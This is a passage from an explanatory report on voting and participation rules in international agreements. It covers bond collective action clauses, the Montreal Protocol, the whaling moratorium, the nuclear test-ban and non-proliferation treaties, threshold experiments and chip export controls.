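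Chung and Papaioannou, two economists at the IMF, found that bonds with the new clauses traded at lower yields than bonds without them between 2014 and early 2020, especially for weaker borrowers. Investors seemed to like the clauses in calm times. Once Ecuador and Argentina were in trouble, the bonds whose restructuring was easier to block became more expensive. Ecuador's single bond without the new clause traded above its other bonds, and Argentina's bonds from 2005 and 2010, which had higher voting thresholds, traded above its newer ones. Some of those older Argentine bonds also paid more interest and repaid principal earlier, so the clause explains only part of the price gap. But their holders insisted on keeping the old voting rules in the bonds they received in exchange, which suggests that they valued those rules.

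### Were the clauses needed?

Bi, Chamon and Zettelmeyer doubt that majority clauses made much difference. Their 2016 paper, *The Problem that Wasn't*, models a restructuring with a very large number of small creditors. According to the summary by Fang and colleagues, majority clauses can bring in every creditor, but so can minimum participation thresholds and exit consents.

A small holder's choice won't decide whether the offer reaches the minimum. If the offer fails, the holder keeps its old bond whatever it answered. If the offer succeeds, the holder ends up with either the new bond or an old one that the departing majority has stripped of its protections. If the stripped bond is worth less than the new one, accepting is the better choice, and no clause has to force the holder to accept. A government could use this method even with contracts that still required unanimity to change payment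 terms.

This fits the evidence that acceptance is about the same with or without a clause, and it probably explains how most small and medium-sized investors behave. It fits the specialist funds less well. A fund with a large stake may be able to vote down the exit consents in its series, and it may value the old bond more than others do because it knows how to sue. Across the restructurings that Fang and colleagues studied, votes under the clauses cut the share of debt that stayed out from about 15% to 7.6%. In Argentina's case, a holdout share below 15% was enough to stop payments to everyone else.

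Two other theoretical papers in their survey find that majority clauses can backfire. In Engelen and Lambsdorff's model, the clauses raise a creditor's payoff from suing alone. Pitchford and Wright find that creditors wait for others to negotiate, which delays a settlement. Experience since 2014 doesn't obviously support either finding, though the longer negotiations after 2020 are consistent with the second.

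### Debts outside the pool

By June 2025 about 79% of outstanding international sovereign bonds contained the new clauses, up from about half five years earlier. Around half of the older bonds will still be outstanding in ten years. Makoff, who once managed a restructuring with ten separate votes, considers a single count across bonds a huge practical improvement. He says the older bonds remain a problem, as do loans and the debts of state-owned companies.

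Loans are the bigger gap because changing the payment terms of a bank loan usually takes every lender's consent. A British-led group produced a model clause in 2022 that would let 75% of the lenders in a loan bind the rest, but market participants told the IMF that nobody had adopted it. One explanation is that no large borrower has been willing to go first, as Mexico did for bonds in 2003. By September 2025, Ghana, Sri Lanka, Suriname and Zambia had finished exchanging their bonds but were still negotiating with some of their other lenders.

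### The euro area's unfinished reform

Since January 2013, euro area members have had to include their own two-limb voting clause in new bonds. Its thresholds match those ICMA later adopted when holders vote in writing, and are higher when they meet in person. Judging by the simulation of Greece's foreign-law bonds, the clause could fail badly against determined funds.

In 2020 the IMF reported that euro-area finance ministers had agreed in principle to switch to single-limb voting from 1 January 2022. The new clause would keep the series-by-series vote and drop the two-limb vote. By then, according to Clifford Chance's *New Euro Area Model Collective Action Clause* (2021), single-limb voting was the norm for governments outside the euro area.

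Those governments put ICMA's clause into their next bonds without needing anyone's permission. The euro area chose to make the change by amending the treaty that governs the European Stability Mechanism, its permanent rescue fund, and every member had to ratify the amendment. Italy did not ratify it. The January 2022 date passed, and in December 2023, after all the other members had approved the amendment, the lower house of Italy's parliament voted against it.

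The amendment also covered the rescue fund's powers, including a new role in helping to wind up failing banks. A parliament couldn't reject any part of it without also rejecting the voting clause. Without Italy's ratification, the other members can't adopt the new clause under the treaty, and the two-limb rule of 2013 still applies to the bonds they issue.

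## The Montreal Protocol and majority decisions that bind dissenting states

The euro area's new voting clause stalled because one government did not ratify it. Environmental treaties risk the same problem whenever new science shows that limits should be stricter. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) unusually lets two-thirds of its members tighten a limit on a chemical for every state that has accepted that limit, including those that vote no.

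The protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. These include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The threat was still largely theoretical when negotiations began, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000). Governments therefore started with a framework treaty without specific limits, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, and added the protocol two years later.

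### Waiting for the large consumers

The protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Eleven small countries could not bring it into force, and any group with more than a third of consumption could delay it by not ratifying. A state could ratify early without much risk, since it would not have to make cuts until states accounting for most consumption had joined. Enough states ratified for the protocol to take effect on schedule.

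The Protocol's original text (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then required a 20% cut from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998. The 50% cut would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Supermajority rules usually help opponents of a new limit, but this one protected the limit, because parties with just over a third of consumption could keep the 50% cut in place.

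### Tightening a limit by vote

Article 2, paragraph 9 covers adjustments, which are changes to the amount or timing of cuts in chemicals the protocol already lists. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The secretariat circulates any proposal six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can vote "as a last resort". The result binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

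Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to represent at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. If three countries had accounted for 55% of that consumption, they could have blocked any adjustment, even if every other party voted for it. They could have done so without attending, because the total included the consumption of absent parties.

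UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990), the text the parties agreed at their second meeting, replaced the consumption test. The two-thirds majority must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. Suppose 100 developing countries and 50 others vote. A proposal needs at least 100 votes, including at least 51 from the first group and 26 from the second. If 25 of the 50 others vote no, it fails even with 125 votes in favour, so a sixth of the votes can block a proposal if they all come from the smaller group.

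DeSombre notes that the change made it easier to act without some important countries, since a large consumer now has one vote like any other country. It also kept the power to block from gradually passing to the states with the latest deadlines, as it probably would have under the old test. Developing countries had ten extra years to make their cuts, so their share of consumption would have grown as richer countries complied.

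The table shows how adjustments transformed the original schedule for industrial countries. It leaves out small allowances for essential uses and for supplying developing countries.

| Chemicals | Limits in the 1987 text | Limits after adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | 80% of the 1986 level from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1992 | Freeze from 1992, zero from 1994 |

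Other adjustments were much smaller. In 1995 the parties lowered one figure in the formula that caps HCFCs, a family of transitional substitutes, from 3.1% to 2.8%.

### Adding a chemical

The parties cannot use an adjustment to control a chemical that is not yet on the lists. They need an amendment, which two-thirds of them can adopt but only binds the states that ratify it. The 1987 text was less clear because it referred to the ratification procedure but also included a sentence making a decision to add a chemical effective once two-thirds had voted for it. The London Amendment deleted that sentence.

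By September 1999, 136 of the protocol's 170 parties had ratified the London Amendment, which added more CFCs and two solvents. Only 99 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, which added HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide, so over 40% of the parties had not accepted its limits seven years later. By contrast, an adjustment to the main CFC schedule would have bound all 170 within months.

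The protocol has 198 parties, including every UN member. About 175 of them have joined the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals that warm the climate without harming ozone.

### Trade with outsiders and payments to poorer members

States that stayed out of the protocol faced trade restrictions under Article 4. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties. They also agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making them. Governments now use this tool on a larger scale in export controls on advanced chips. From 1993, a member that exported CFCs to a non-party had to count them as its own consumption. If it produced 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party, its consumption would be 100 tonnes, not 80. The London Amendment banned such exports.

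Under these rules, a state lost more trade by staying out as membership grew. If members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, a producer outside could sell only to the remaining third, and a country without its own factories had few places left to buy from. A state that stayed out but met the limits and reported its data could ask the parties for an exemption, so the restrictions depended more on its conduct than on whether it had joined.

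The London Amendment also requires members to treat any state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical. A member can still refuse to ratify an amendment, but it then risks losing trade in the chemicals the amendment covers.

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay each cut by ten years. In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of switching to other chemicals. Tying the money to costs limited what a state could gain by holding out for more. An executive committee of 14 states checks the spending, and at its third meeting it rejected every work programme that the fund's implementing agencies had submitted.

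In exchange, developing countries gained some protection if the money did not arrive. Under the amended text, their ability to comply depends on the funding. A country that cannot meet its limits because funding or technology transfer fell short can notify the secretariat, and the parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider its case. DeSombre wrote in 2000 that large developing countries might still refuse to phase out the chemicals, and that this risk followed directly from the way the treaty had attracted those countries. Under the later schedule, production of the main CFCs for developing countries' basic needs had to end by 2010.

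It's hard to say how much of the near-universal membership is due to the trade restrictions, because the funding and the substitutes arrived at about the same time. DeSombre gives industry much of the credit for the treaty's success. US producers expected strict national rules and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. DuPont, the main American manufacturer, joined the call for international limits during the negotiations. Some of the largest CFC producers also developed the substitutes, so they had a new product to sell, which is rare among companies regulated by a treaty.

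### Has the vote ever bound a dissenter?

The parties appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so the binding vote has probably never been used against a state that opposed it. The threat of a vote may still have helped produce consensus, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has reason to bargain over dates and exemptions instead of refusing outright. But consensus would also have been easy if most governments wanted the cuts anyway, and the record doesn't show which explanation matters more.

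An outvoted party could also withdraw on one year's notice, once it had been subject to the first limits for four years. Leaving would expose it to the trade restrictions, and an adjustment could take effect before the party's notice ran out. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, who studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014, found that exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they need unanimity. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weaker states that might later be outvoted.

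### When a state obeys a vote it lost

Courts enforce new terms on an outvoted bondholder, but usually nobody can force an outvoted state to close its factories. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask when such a state would comply anyway. An earlier version, Maggi and Morelli (2003), *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, sets out their model in detail.

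In the model, members face one proposal after another, and each proposal works only if everyone takes part. Members don't know in advance which proposals they will favour. If a proposal goes ahead, those who favour it gain and those who oppose it lose. An outvoted member can avoid this loss by ignoring the decision, but cooperation then ends for good, so it will obey only if the future benefits of membership are worth more to it than avoiding the loss now.

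Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states take part. Each supporter of a proposal gains 4 if it goes ahead, and each opponent loses 8. With seven supporters, the total gain of 28 exceeds the three opponents' loss of 24. With six, the four opponents' loss of 32 exceeds the gain of 24. If a court could enforce the vote, the best rule would require seven votes out of ten.

Now suppose that no court exists and that each state has an 80% chance of favouring any given proposal, independently of the others. Under the seven-vote rule, a member gains 1.74 per decision on average, after allowing for the times it loses. Let δ be the value today of a gain of 1 at the next decision. An outvoted member complies if

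8 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1.74,

which requires δ to be at least 0.82. The next table repeats the calculation for stricter rules.

| Votes needed out of ten | Average gain per member per decision | Lowest δ at which an outvoted state obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.74 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.66 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.43 | No state is outvoted |

Raising the threshold from seven to nine makes compliance harder to sustain. The outvoted state still loses 8, and it has less to gain from staying because fewer good proposals pass. The optimal rule in the model is therefore either the one that would be best with a court or full unanimity. Below 0.82 in the example, unanimity is the only rule that holds, though members gain only a quarter as much from it.

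Majority rule is easier to sustain when governments are patient and expect to stay in office, when the organisation makes decisions often, or when members usually agree. In the example, if members' preferences were almost perfectly aligned, a δ of about 0.71 would be enough. High stakes make majority rule harder to sustain. If one rare proposal would reduce each opponent's payoff by 20 instead of 8, δ would have to be at least 0.92. Maggi and Morelli conclude that an organisation may do best to decide technical matters by majority and sensitive ones by unanimity, as the European Union does.

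Supporters can also pay opponents to comply, but if the payments are too large, supporters will be tempted to vote no and pose as opponents. In the example, this happens when a fixed payment exceeds about 0.8, and a payment of 0.8 lowers the required δ only from 0.82 to about 0.80. If δ is low enough, no payment can make majority rule work.

In the model, the punishment for a single defection is the end of cooperation for everyone. Maggi and Morelli admit that members would be tempted to start cooperating again, and suggest that expelling the defector would be more credible. They also predict that growing organisations may switch from unanimity to majority rule but never back. They know of hardly any that have switched back, but they do not test the model statistically.

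The Montreal Protocol fits the model fairly well. Its members meet regularly and vote on the dates and percentages of cuts to chemicals they have already agreed to limit, but each state must consent individually to limits on new ones. However, the model assumes that a state gets little or nothing from a joint effort it does not join, whereas a thicker ozone layer protects everyone. Even a state that wants the treaty to succeed might therefore prefer to let others make the cuts. The protocol's trade restrictions partly address this problem by withholding some trade from states that stay out.

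### Opting out of the whaling ban

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) also allows a large majority to tighten limits, but members can opt out. Each member has one vote, and three-quarters of those voting can change the Schedule, the part of the treaty that sets catch limits and closed seasons. A government then has 90 days to object. If one does, the change is delayed for at least another 90 days so that others can object too. It then binds everyone except the objectors. The second period helps a government that would stop whaling only if its competitors did, because it can see which governments have objected before it decides.

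Governments used this right well before the ban on commercial whaling. In a letter that the Marine Mammal Commission reprinted, the Soviet Union said it had voted against a ban on killing sperm whales in one area. It now objected to the ban and considered it "invalid for itself".

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The majority was 78% of the votes cast. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, according to the Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018). In the first season under the ban, Soviet ships killed 3,028 minke whales in the Antarctic and Japanese ships killed 1,941, according to the Commission's *Total Catches*.

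Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. The three-quarters vote had not bound Japan, but Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988 after the United States threatened to revoke its access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. Japan still killed 17,637 whales between 1987 and 2019 under another article of the convention, which lets governments issue permits for scientific research.

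In 2014 Australia won a case against Japan's Antarctic whaling programme at the International Court of Justice. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) reports that Japan left the whaling convention in 2019, stopped its Antarctic whaling and now hunts in its own waters. Norway and Russia have never withdrawn their objections to the moratorium, and Norway still hunts commercially.

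Iceland had not objected to the ban by the deadline, so the ban applied to it. It left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the paragraph containing the ban. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling. By leaving and rejoining, it obtained an exemption that it could no longer claim as a continuing member.

*End Commercial Whaling* (EIA UK, 2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986 under objections, reservations and research permits, or outside the convention. It also credits the ban on commercial whaling with saving several species of great whale from extinction. The two findings are compatible because most countries stopped hunting, and the objectors could not undo the benefit of each whale that others spared. The right to opt out also let a government join the convention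 in 1946 without fear that later votes would end its whaling. Without that right, it might have stayed out, and none of the limits would have bound it.

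## Two nuclear treaties, one blocked and one extended by majority

Iceland could leave the whaling convention and return on better terms because the convention did not depend on any one member. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, cannot take legal effect until all 44 states on an annexed list have ratified it. Its members promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", as reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a notice from the CTBTO, the body preparing to run the treaty. Nine of the 44 have still not ratified, so the treaty is not in force.

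The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which all but five members renounce nuclear weapons, required much less agreement. It took effect after 43 ratifications, and in 1995 a simple majority was enough to make it permanent for all members.

### How the list reached 44

Most of the governments negotiating the test ban in Geneva wanted the treaty to enter into force easily. Japan suggested requiring 30 ratifications, Sweden 40 including the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, and Australia and Indonesia 60. Johnson, who reported on the talks for disarmament groups, writes in *Unfinished Business* (2009) that Britain, France, Russia and later China held out for a stricter condition. They wanted to bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes and had stayed out of the NPT. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a simple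 number would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.

In March 1996 Britain floated a formula that covered only those three and the five recognised nuclear powers. Japan and South Africa feared it would legitimise the three as nuclear states, Arab governments would not accept anything that seemed to do the same for Israel, and India and Israel objected to being singled out. The negotiators needed a neutral-looking rule that included all eight.

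In May the chair, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed a list of the 37 states hosting key monitoring stations. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring network. The final list consists of the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Geneva negotiating body and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having nuclear power or research reactors. These criteria left out Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to hold up the treaty.

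Several governments saw the danger and proposed ways round it. The United States suggested requiring ratification by only 95% of the listed states, or 42 of the 44. That would still have failed, since no more than 36 have ever ratified at one time. Under Ramaker's proposal of 20 June, if the full list had not ratified after five years, 75 ratifications would be enough, unless a state that had ratified asked for a conference, which could then decide by a two-thirds majority. States that disliked the result could postpone their own membership. More than 80 states had ratified by late 2001, so under this rule the treaty could have taken effect in 2002. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the proposal.

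Britain softened its position at the end of June, after President Clinton raised the matter with Prime Minister John Major, but by then the text was nearly final. Russia's position may have been softer than it looked. A former US official told Johnson of a memo in which Moscow offered to conclude the treaty among the five nuclear powers alone if the talks failed. The memo is known here only from that official's recollection, and the negotiators in Geneva were apparently unaware of it.

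India vetoed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Assembly that her country would never sign, and that the treaty would never enter into force while it included the list of states that had to ratify it. The governments voting yes therefore knew that one of those states had already refused. British officials had hoped the strict rule would persuade Pakistan to sign and leave India isolated, but Pakistan voted for the treaty and did not sign it.

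Johnson contrasts the list with the lower bars of earlier arms treaties.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Time from signing to taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | Under three months |
| NPT, 1968 | The same three and any 40 others | About 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 | Just over four years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in effect after 30 years |

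She thinks a low bar for a treaty to take effect can put more pressure on a reluctant government than a strict one. Once the chemical weapons treaty was certain to take effect, the Clinton administration could tell the Senate that the United States would lose posts and influence by staying out, and the Senate gave way. But a low bar doesn't guarantee that holdouts will join. France and China joined the NPT only in 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have, which is what Weston worried about.

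### Who is missing, and why they wait

Of the states whose ratification is required, 35 have ratified, according to *History of the Treaty* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

Much of the delay comes from states waiting for one another. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so 34 senators can block it, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the CTBT by 51 votes to 48. *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* (Johnson, 2018) reports that Chinese officials said in 2012 that Beijing would ratify once US ratification was certain. They had considered going first but decided that Washington would accept the concession and give nothing in return, as they thought it had done with Russia's. Indian officials saw no point in reopening the question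 until the United States and China had ratified. Pakistan's stated position in 1996 was that it would follow India, though some Indians suspected it would then hold out for money or political favours.

If each of these four governments had a 70% chance (an invented figure) of ratifying once the one before it had, the chance that all four would ratify would be about 24%, even before counting the other states on the list. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, one of those states, Egypt, says that calls for the test ban to take effect must also address the states outside the NPT and disarmament by the nuclear powers.

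Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but in November 2023 President Putin signed a law revoking the ratification, arguing that Russia should be in the same position as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. If the treaty had been in force, the clause quoted in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) would have required Russia to give six months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. Because it was not in force, Russia needed only a domestic law, and it remains a signatory. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), Russian officials blame the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect, although Russia was among the loudest advocates of the list.

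### Restraint without a treaty in force

Governments set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Since then only India and Pakistan, in May 1998, and North Korea, six times between 2006 and 2017, have openly tested. None of the three had signed the treaty, and no signatory is confirmed to have tested since signing.

The monitoring network also works, on a provisional basis. It was about 60% complete when North Korea exploded its first device on 9 October 2006. More than 20 stations detected the tremor, and signatories had an automatic estimate of its location and size within two hours. Analysts then narrowed the site to about 880 square kilometres. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, about 7,000 kilometres away, detected the radioactive gas xenon-133. The system was built to detect explosions of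 one kiloton, and this one was smaller.

The organisation cannot send inspectors until the treaty takes effect. Approving an inspection would then need 30 votes in a 51-member executive council, which does not yet exist. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very low-yield test at Lop Nur in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). Inspectors might have settled the matter. President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis". Russia has made a similar threat, and both Russia and China deny having tested (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The monitoring system is also short of money (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026).

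It is hard to say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. The older nuclear powers had decades of test data and could turn to computer simulation, as Ghose complained in 1996, so they may have given up fairly little by stopping. And a state that stops voluntarily can start again without breaking a treaty in force. The governments that met in 2025 to promote ratification conceded in a draft declaration that moratoria lack the "permanent and legally binding effect" of a treaty in force (CTBT Article XIV Conference (2025)).

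### The 1995 decision to make the NPT permanent

In 1968 several states without nuclear weapons, including Italy, were unwilling to renounce them for good. Article X of the NPT therefore provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of all the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This vote could not end the treaty at once or change its obligations. Changing the obligations requires the approval of all five nuclear powers as well as a majority, and the change binds only the states that ratify it.

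The conference opened in New York in April 1995, with Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka presiding. The treaty had 178 parties, so a decision needed 90 votes. The United States and its allies wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and a group of other developing countries proposed successive 25-year periods, which would have let them press the nuclear powers on disarmament at each renewal. Delegates also argued over whether the ballot should be secret, because governments voting openly might fear displeasing the United States.

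Canada then gathered more than 100 governments behind a resolution for indefinite extension, and the result was no longer in doubt. Dhanapala still wanted to avoid a ballot. A vote such as 110 to 60 would have bound the 60 but left them resentful, and any of them could have withdrawn on three months' notice. On 11 May the conference adopted a package without a vote. Under the extension decision, the treaty continues indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome, so states that disliked it did not have to say they agreed.

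The reluctant states got promises in exchange:

- The parties would hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before it.
- They would complete a test-ban treaty no later than 1996, begin talks on banning the production of nuclear explosive material, and make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.
- A separate resolution, which the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored, called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. This was for Arab governments that objected to a permanent treaty while Israel remained outside it.

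The promises had mixed results. China tested a bomb within days of the conference, and in June France announced that it would resume testing. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, with the list of 44 in it. The talks on explosive material have never properly begun, and a planned 2012 conference on the Middle East did not take place. Some of these failures might have happened anyway. But because the extension was permanent and the promises were political, the reluctant states had given up their threat to refuse renewal and had little left to bargain with.

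As with the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, no country had to be outvoted. But the voting rule's influence is clearer here because Canada had already counted a majority in favor of the extension. Opponents could no longer stop it, so they bargained over what they would get in return. If Article X had required unanimity, Indonesia or Syria could have insisted on a fixed term.

### Staying outside and walking out

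The majority had no power over India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined. It also could not stop a member from leaving, because Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suspended the notice in June with one day left. On 10 January 2003 it announced that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice. Other governments replied that the old notice had lapsed and that North Korea had to start a new three-month notice period. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The parties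 have never ruled on it, and the chairs of their meetings have kept North Korea's nameplate in custody to avoid a decision on whether to display it.

The legal dispute made little practical difference, because even on the strictest reading of the notice rule, North Korea could have left in April 2003, three and a half years before its first nuclear test. After the test, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, but it has not returned to the treaty.

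### What an entry threshold does

Economists have studied this choice mostly in environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asks which treaties hold together without a court to enforce them, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He finds that such a treaty can attract many members only if cooperation adds little to what states would have done anyway.

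A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Each of ten states would lose 3.5 by restraining itself, and each state's restraint is worth 1 to every state, including itself. No state would restrain itself alone, but if all ten do, each gains 10 − 3.5, or 6.5. Restraint becomes worthwhile for a group once it has four members, when each gains 0.5. A fifth state would gain 1.5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so the treaty stops at four members.

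The treaty could also include a clause under which nobody is bound until a minimum number of states have ratified. If the minimum is seven and six have ratified, the next state gets 3.5 by joining and nothing by refusing, so it joins.

| Minimum number of members | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (four join) | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
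| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

With identical states, the highest threshold is best. Suppose instead that restraint would cost one of the ten states 12, perhaps because its weapons programme still needs tests. Under a threshold of ten, that state would lose 2 by joining, so it refuses and every state gets nothing. A threshold of nine would have given the others 5.5 each. Under a threshold of ten, the nine could pay the last state to join, but it knows that they would gain 58.5 in total if it did and can ask for most of that.

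States must also believe that the threshold will be enforced. If a treaty needs ten ratifications and the tenth state refuses, the other nine would do better to go ahead without it, and the tenth may refuse because it expects them to. Austria proposed something close to this for the test ban, with the states that had ratified applying it provisionally. In the model in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009), countries choose the threshold before deciding whether to sign. They settle on a minimum that produces a partial coalition, and some that accept the rule never intend to join.

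Britain's case for the list was instead based on the view that a test ban without India, Israel and Pakistan would be worth very little. If so, the world would lose almost nothing by waiting for them. The evidence since 1996 is mostly against this view, because the five recognised nuclear powers did not openly resume testing after India, Pakistan and North Korea tested.

### Thresholds in the laboratory

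Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, gave each member of a seven-person group $5 to keep or hand over. If enough people gave, all seven received a $10 bonus. They varied what happened to the money.

| Rule | Giver, if enough give | Keeper, if enough give | Giver, if too few give | Keeper, if too few give | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | $10 | $15 | $0 | $5 | About half |
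| Refund if too few give | $10 | $15 | $5 | $5 | About six in ten |
| Keepers must pay if enough give | $10 | $10 | $0 | $5 | Nearly nine in ten |

The refund works like an entry threshold, since nobody pays for a deal that fails. It helped a little, but forcing the keepers to pay, which is roughly what a collective action clause does, helped much more. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the refund did less because it made people more confident that others would give, and so more tempted to keep their own $5. The stakes were tiny, and the experimenter could collect from the keepers, which nobody can do with a state outside a treaty.

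In Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl's *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, people chose whether to join a scheme, which bound its joiners to contribute only if they all agreed to it. Each token contributed paid every member of the group either 0.4 or 0.65 tokens. At 0.4, three joiners can gain without the fourth, because if each contributes one token, each gets back 1.2. Yet joiners often voted down schemes that left somebody out, and most of the schemes they adopted included all four. People gave up money to avoid letting someone free-ride, and governments facing voters may well do the same.

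*Minimum participation rules for the provision of public goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2013) compared a rule requiring everyone to join with weaker rules. The full-participation rule worked best because it left nobody to free-ride. The weaker rules did not produce more agreements, although negotiators usually assume that a lower bar will. But all the players had the same payoffs, so none was in a position like India's, and the result is what one would expect from the table of ten identical states.

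Players who face a common danger can fail even without such an opponent. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40, and the group had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common account. If the group fell short, its members lost whatever they had kept, with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10% depending on the group. At 90%, only five of ten groups reached the target, even though a player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20, while one who paid nothing in a group that fell short could expect to keep €4. One of ten groups reached the target at 50%, and none did at 10%.

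## Chip export controls and states outside an agreement

Members of an agreement can't outvote a state that never joined, but they can refuse to sell it something it needs, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with ozone-depleting chemicals. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. Although these controls don't enforce any agreement to limit AI, they are the best available evidence of how far a few suppliers could restrain a state that refused to join one.

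### The veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate such controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc. The founders agreed on it in December 1995, when Western governments wanted to ease Russia's access to the world market in high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia became a member.

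Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep a common list of goods to control, and each government decides which licences to grant. Adding a technology requires the consent of all 42 members and can take three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The rules provide no way to expel a member, so removing Russia would require its consent.

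Russia has vetoed new entries for dual-use technologies on export control lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The blocked items include quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The export control groups still made small updates to their lists, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes the lists as "updated and improved".

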